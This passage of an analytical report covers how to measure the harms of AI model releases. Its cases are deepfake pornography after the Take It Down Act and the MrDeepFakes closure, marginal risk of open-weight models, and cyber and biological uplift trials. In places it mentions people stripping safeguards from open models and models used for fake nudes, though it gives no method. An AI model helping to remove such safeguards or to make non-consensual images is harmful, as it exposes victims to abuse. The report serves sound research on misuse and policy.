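while chance alone moves such a total by about 100. A flat crime rate after the launch would be almost guaranteed, and it would tell us very little. More useful outcomes would be the ones that worried OpenAI's advisers, such as emotional dependence and use by minors. Researchers could ask about the first in surveys of both groups, with their consent.

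### The Take It Down Act and three forums

The laws discussed so far mostly punish the person who makes or shares a picture. The American Take It Down Act also puts a duty on platforms. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025 and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May. It makes publishing NCII a federal crime, whether the image is real or AI-generated. As Mai and colleagues explain, platforms must act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission.

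In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the Take It Down Act discouraged people from sharing synthetic sexual images. They used the House vote as their starting date because Trump was by then widely expected to sign the bill. A week later MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed after a service provider cut it off. The two events were too close together for the researchers to separate their effects, so they treated them as one.

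Their method, called synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the change by using data that the change should not have affected. Suppose a site's deepfake section gets 100 posts a week, and a blend of 70 per cent of its celebrity section and 30 per cent of its amateur section has tracked it closely for months. If the blend is at 110 after the change and the deepfake section is at 150, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts a week.

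Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for 4chan, an anonymous message board, and for two pornographic sites that they call A and B. They collected weekly figures from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if the law had targeted it, then ranked the real result among these dummy results.

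| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
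| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The increases on 4chan and Site A are large. On 4chan's request board, the increase was about a third of the average for the whole period, which was roughly 10,000 posts a week. In Site A's section, it was about half of an average of about 1,500. The 4chan result is less certain, because coming first of ten would happen by chance one time in ten, and because all of 4chan had been down for 11 days shortly before the vote.

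The researchers conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity around without suppressing it. The figures do show that it did not collapse. They do not show that the law had no effect, because the gap combines at least three things:

gap = effect of the law + arrivals from MrDeepFakes + growth from better AI tools.

If the law had discouraged 200 posts a week on Site A, while the other two added 937, the gap would still be +737.

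Better tools are the most serious difficulty. An improved image generator brings more posts to a section for AI fakes but not to one for ordinary amateur photographs, so posting in the two sections would diverge even if Congress had done nothing. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found a steep rise in downloadable models of real people in August 2024, the month the image generator Flux came out. Video generators were spreading in 2025, during the period that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. The rise on Site A began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March, but a new tool would explain the rise equally well.

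The results from Site B also look more like an effect of tools than of a law on NCII. The increase was in pictures tagged as AI-generated, which include pictures of invented people. The "fakes" section, which is specifically for pictures altered to look like someone else, changed little, and celebrity posts fell if anything. The authors acknowledge that users may have been avoiding incriminating labels. In that case the law did affect behaviour, but only in how people described their pictures.

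The timing limits what the study can show about how the Act works in practice. Platforms had a year after the signing to set up removal procedures, so the data end months before the 48-hour rule applied. Site A ignores removal requests and appears to run from Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a complaint.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86 per cent asked for a synthetic sexual picture of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. This is the study's most disturbing finding, and it does not depend on the counterfactual.

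### Where people went after MrDeepFakes and Civitai

In February 2018, Reddit banned its deepfakes group, which had over 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepFakes opened about a week later, and Ding and colleagues write that many members moved there. People came to use the site for technical help as well as pictures, and the makers of a popular face-swapping program sent their users there for support.

It would be natural to assume that the same thing happened in reverse in May 2025, and that the new posts on Site A came from people who had lost MrDeepFakes. The numbers don't fit. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts with media from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or

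48,734 / (7 × 52) ≈ 134 posts a week.

The gap on Site A alone was more than five times that. Site A had about 2,500 extra contributors over 23 weeks, more than MrDeepFakes ever had, although this counts someone again if they stop posting for two months and return. Displaced posters can explain only a small part of the growth, unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier towards the end. Some of its millions of visitors may have started to post or make requests once they could no longer just browse. But much of the increase was probably new activity that would have happened anyway.

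The closure therefore looks less futile than the word "displacement" implies. If most of the growth elsewhere had other causes, the closure may have removed some activity for good. Counts of posts on other forums also don't measure any loss from the breakup of a community of experienced makers.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their findings with an earlier American study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith of two large sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018. Within months, advertisements and visitors on offshore sites had increased substantially, while prostitution arrests and violence against women showed no apparent change. The American study measured both the trade and recorded offences, whereas for deepfakes there are only counts of posts.

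There is less research on Civitai's ban in May 2025 on models that imitate real people. Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15 per cent, were add-on models of real individuals. The 5,000 or so models that users moved to Hugging Face equal about 15 per cent of those 33,804. This share understates how many of the banned models survive, because many remain on users' computers or circulate in private groups. *Monet* (2026) cites a guide by SeaArt, a rival site, on how to find models that Civitai has deleted, so people evidently still wanted them.

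The ban may also have affected the forum figures. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, five days before the House vote, and stopped taking card payments a month later. Someone who could no longer download a model of a particular woman could ask a stranger on 4chan to make the picture for him. Download counts from Civitai and Hugging Face, before and after the ban, would show how many people switched to Hugging Face for the models and how many stopped downloading them.

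## How to measure the effect of a model release

Most of the studies described so far began after the change they examined, so researchers had to use data that others had collected for different purposes. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Date of change | Reversible? | Comparison group | Outcome counted | Main source of false change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish legalisation | 1967 for texts, 1 July 1969 for pictures, though access grew earlier | Yes; parliament reversed part of it in 1980 | Other crimes; larger towns against the rest, until 1968 | Registered sex crimes | Readiness to report |
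| Czech pornography | Late 1989 | Yes, by law | Other crimes | Reported child abuse and rape | Collapse of the regime; a decline already under way |
| American home internet | Gradual, 1998–2003 | Hardly | States where access grew more slowly | Reported rape | Other differences between states, such as computer ownership |
| Norwegian broadband | 2000–2008, by municipality | Hardly | Municipalities connected later | Reports, charges and convictions | Keener or faster-growing municipalities connecting first |
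| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | No | None; DALL-E 2 is a loose one | Sexual models and images found online | How hard people search, and how openly users share |
| Grok on X | 29 December 2025, with limits in January 2026 | Yes | None used; free and paying users were available | Sexualised images in public replies | Publicity; differing definitions |
| Take It Down Act | House vote, 28 April 2025 | Yes, by law | Blend of other forum sections | Forum posts | Better AI tools; the closure of MrDeepFakes |

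The changes in access to AI have more exact dates than Denmark's, but none of the AI studies had a comparison group as good as Norway's municipalities. The AI studies also count pictures, models and posts, whereas the older studies count crimes reported to the police. The AI counts therefore help show how much material circulates, but not what its users go on to do.

Researchers could have foreseen nearly everything in the last column. That is the best reason to design a study before a release.

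### Testing a change to a hosted model

Suppose a company's image generator refuses to edit photographs of real people, and the company plans to remove this restriction. Researchers want to know whether the change will lead to more fake nudes.

Researchers first need a date on which access really changes. If the company opens the feature to everyone at once, there will be no comparison group. It could instead pick 20 of 40 cities by lot and open the feature there three months early. Drawing lots among individual users would be simpler, but most of the people at risk are not users. A classmate whose account has the feature can still make a fake nude of a girl whose account lacks it. Classmates usually live in the same city, so a comparison of cities captures most of this harm. The company should also hold back its advertising, so that publicity does not blur the result as it did with Grok.

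Next, the researchers should measure how many people use the feature. Suppose that 2 per cent of residents in the early cities do, and that reports of fake nudes rise there by 3 per 100,000 residents more than in the other cities. If the feature affects reports only through its users, the effect is

3 / 0.02 = 150 reports per 100,000 users.

Dividing by 0.02 also multiplies any error by 50, so the researchers should publish both figures.

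They should write down their outcomes, and how they will analyse them, before they see any results. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, and the feature has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

A comparison series helps to separate the feature's effect from general trends. Reports of real nude photographs shared without consent would suit this study. If they rise as fast as reports of fakes, victims have probably become more willing to come forward. The series is imperfect because some abusers may switch from real pictures to fake ones.

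The researchers also have to track how hard anyone is looking. They could ask consenting adults for fake nudes of themselves, post these where moderators should find them, and see what share the moderators catch. Suppose moderators find 600 abusive images before the launch and 800 after it, but also catch 60 per cent of the planted images before and 80 per cent after. Then

600 / 0.6 = 800 / 0.8 = 1,000,

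and the amount of abuse has not changed.

Finally, the researchers should survey potential victims in both groups of cities, including those who never reported anything. In the Thorn survey, about 6 per cent of American teenagers said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. The researchers would need about 2,500 teenagers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 6 and 8 per cent, and more if teenagers in the same city tend to give similar answers. A survey misses victims who never learn of the pictures, but the company's logs include those pictures.

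### What is left to compare when the weights are open

An open-weight release cannot be randomized by city, because the download link works everywhere on the same day. Restricting who may download the model is unlikely to help for long. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in March 2023 with restrictions on who could have it. These were so hard to enforce that the weights were effectively public.

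Use is also harder to measure, but measuring it is still possible. Many people run open models on a hosting company's computers, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialised hosts know which models they are running. Researchers could ask these hosts for weekly counts of each model's use. The counts would cover lawful users better than abusers, who have good reason to run the model at home.

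Since everyone gains access at once, a study has to compare people who gained more access with people who gained less. Access varies partly because people have different hardware. Kapoor and colleagues note that many well-known image generators can run on an iPhone or a MacBook, but the largest language models cannot. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

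Researchers could study the image generators of 2022 by comparing districts where many households owned a powerful graphics card with districts where few did. But young men buy many of those cards to play games, so the districts would differ in other ways, much as American states with more computers did. Owning the hardware also matters less once someone offers the model as a service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential misusers into four tiers by skill and computing power, and warns that the tiers interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

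A model's ability also varies by language. A model that writes fluent English but clumsy Danish would first help fraudsters who target English speakers, so researchers could compare the change in reported email fraud in the two languages. The comparison would work only until someone fine-tuned the model on Danish, and it would not work for harm from generated images.

Later tools may be the most promising source of variation because they can change who is at risk. DreamBooth, for example, extended the risk to people who were not celebrities. If it increased abuse, reports from private individuals should have risen more than reports from celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the company ActiveFence that discussion threads about making fake sexual images of private individuals rose by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. This rise is consistent with such an effect, but the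 estimate has no matching figure for celebrities. DreamBooth also came out only a month after the model, so the comparison could separate their effects only if victims or moderators had recorded whether each picture showed a celebrity or a private individual.

All of these comparisons would underestimate the total effect if the less exposed group was affected too.

### Marginal risk

A release can also be followed by harm that would have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues built their paper around this problem. Their version of marginal risk covers only deliberate misuse, and it compares open models with either closed models or existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits the two baselines to a policy brief by some of the same people, but the full method comes from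 the 2024 paper. It has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

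The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be correct but was not enough to show that open models had added risk. They then applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for NCII, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and could easily get round the safeguards.

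A researcher applying the method to Denmark would have asked how many pornographic pictures Danes could already get in June 1969. That is a better question than whether pornography causes crime, because access had been growing for years by then.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of not releasing a model, and that it covers only threats somebody has already thought of.

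Developers now use marginal risk to justify releases. Reflection AI says that it applied a marginal risk framework throughout its assessment of Beam, and it concluded that the model made no material difference to biological risk compared with other open-weight models. With that baseline, every open model on the market makes the next one easier to approve. Suppose that each release adds 7 per cent to the risk, which might well look immaterial beside the model before it. After ten releases the risk has nearly doubled:

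1.07¹⁰ = 1.97.

Tse and colleagues raise the same concern, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release. They also argue that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm a model could cause later, since people go on altering it and connecting it to new tools. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework together. Z.AI's involvement makes the criticism more credible, because accepting it would make the company's own releases harder to justify.

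The compounding problem is a reason to use a fixed baseline, perhaps the tools available in a particular year, and to report the change since then alongside the change since the last model. Marginal risk is still worth measuring, because without some baseline a developer would be blamed for everything people could already do with a search engine.

### What a null result can exclude

When a study finds no significant change, its readers need to know how large a change it could have missed. For counts of events, a rough formula is

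smallest detectable rise ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / N),

where N is the number of events expected in each of the two periods if nothing changes. The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, from requiring 80 per cent power. Power is the chance that a study will detect a rise that is really there. The formula assumes that events are independent of each other, that the periods are equally long, and that nothing else affects the count.

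Danish police registered about 260 rapes in 1964. A comparison of two single years at that level could detect a rise of

2.8 × √(2 / 260) = 0.25,

or 25 per cent. Comparing five years with five years gives 1,300 events in each period and brings the detectable rise down to 11 per cent. But 1964 was a high year, and with the five-year average of about 200 the two figures are 28 and 13 per cent. An increase of 5 per cent would then mean ten more reported rapes a year, and even the ten-year study would probably miss it.

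These are best cases, because the Danish counts varied more than the formula assumes. Registered rapes rose by 86, from about 173 in 1963 to 259 in 1964, when chance would typically produce a difference of about 21 between two such years. One offender with many victims, or a change in how the police counted, can change the total much more than independent events would.

The formula breaks down for rare events, where the calculation has to allow for the larger random variation in the higher count. If r is the ratio of the new rate to the old one and n the number of events expected in the first period, the smallest detectable r satisfies

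ln r = 2.8 × √(1/n + 1/(r × n)).

If an event happens once a year and a study compares one five-year period with the next, n is 5. A fourfold rise, to 20 events, just about meets the condition, since ln 4 = 1.39 and 2.8 × √(1/5 + 1/20) = 1.40. If the rate doubled, the study would more likely than not find no significant change.

### Assistance with cyberattacks

Cyber incidents are common enough that a country recording 10,000 a year could in principle detect a change of 4 per cent from one year to the next. It would be difficult to attribute that change to a model, because attackers do not usually leave evidence of which model they used, if any, and defenders use the same models to find the same flaws.

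Even a hosted provider's logs only partly solve this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that asking a model to find a flaw in software is not necessarily misuse, since a security engineer and a criminal may make the same request.

The figures from autumn 2026 are hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a rise in reported flaws doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks. It could mean that defenders are doing well, because people often look for flaws so that the software's maker can repair them. Lambert similarly thought the news that emergency responders were overstretched looked like "the system working". He was also reluctant to draw conclusions from a large suspected theft at the cryptocurrency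 exchange Binance, because that industry has always had such thefts.

A better outcome measure would be the number of flaws that attackers exploit before most users have installed the patch. Researchers would still need to record how many investigators were looking for such attacks, since investigators may notice more of them in busy months.

Staged releases offer a possible comparison. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to organisations such as the US government because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June 2026 the company opened the technology to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Z.AI also released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access through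 its own service, and finally the company published the weights.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. This suggests that restricting a hosted model gives defenders about half a year before people can download something comparable, although models with similar scores may not be equally useful in a real attack.

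Researchers could use that half-year. Suppose that the organisations with early access check and repair some programs but not others. If comparable open weights then help attackers, exploitation should rise more in the programs that nobody checked:

effect = (unchecked after − unchecked before) − (checked after − checked before).

The organisations would probably check the most important programs first, and attackers prefer those too, so the comparison would be valid only if the two sets of programs had similar trends beforehand. The estimate would also combine the harm from the release with the protection from the early repairs. It could show that a head start for defenders was worth having, but not how many attacks the open model caused.

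### Assistance with biological weapons

Biological attacks are so rare that counting them is almost pointless. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one occurs every 50 years and that a new model makes them ten times as likely. The expected number over the next five years would be one, and the chance of seeing none at all would be

e⁻¹ = 0.37.

Five years without an incident would therefore be unsurprising even after a tenfold increase in the risk. Researchers instead run uplift studies, in which they give people a task, let some of them use a model, and compare the results.

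The early studies found little effect from access to a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

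The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

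Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This null result is weak evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

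Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a large effect from those models unlikely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

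The result was very different for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

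The contrast could mean that written advice does not make up for a lack of practical skill, such as keeping cells alive. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that this is only part of the explanation. They read the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial and looked closely at a task that begins with choosing materials on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

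If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a null result from mid-2025 is poor evidence about the models people can use now.

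Reflection AI ran a newer but much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one of the two remaining Kimi K3 users earned about 85 per cent of that group's points.

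With groups this small, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. If one person in ten scored above zero with one model, at least seven in ten would have had to do so with the other. The company acknowledges that the trial was small and its results were not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure how much either one helped. The many zeros suggest that most novices make no progress in an afternoon with either model, which is mildly reassuring.

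Most of these trials recruited novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) gives the number of cases as five. These cases involved worrying research, not attacks, and the number depends on how closely Anthropic was looking. But the developer of an open-weight model could not produce even this count for people running the model on their own machines.

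### Whether a clean record should count in favour of release

People who favour open release argue that critics have predicted disasters from one model after another, and that anyone who wants to restrict a useful technology should be able to point to the harm. Openness has benefits now, while the harms are often hypothetical. On this view, each year without a recorded attack should make everyone a little less worried. Kapoor and colleagues support part of this argument by demanding evidence of marginal risk, but they did not claim that a lack of evidence proves a release safe.

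Others put the burden of proof on the developer, because nobody can recall an open model once the harm appears. Companies have sometimes acted on this principle with hosted models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

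How much a clean record is worth depends on how likely the harm was to leave a record. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a release is seriously harmful, and no harm is recorded in the first year. If serious harm would show up in the records 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02.

If it would show up only 5 per cent of the time, the probability hardly moves:

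(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) = 0.19.

Advocates of release can therefore cite a lack of recorded harm as good evidence about harms that are common, quick to appear and easy to notice. It is much weaker evidence about fake nudes that the victims never see, and almost no evidence about biological weapons.

A staged release lets a developer collect some evidence before it commits to a full release, and Tse and colleagues recommend it for models of intermediate risk. But the early users of GLM-5.3 were vetted security partners. People who pass such vetting are the least likely to misuse a model, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what everyone else will do with the weights.
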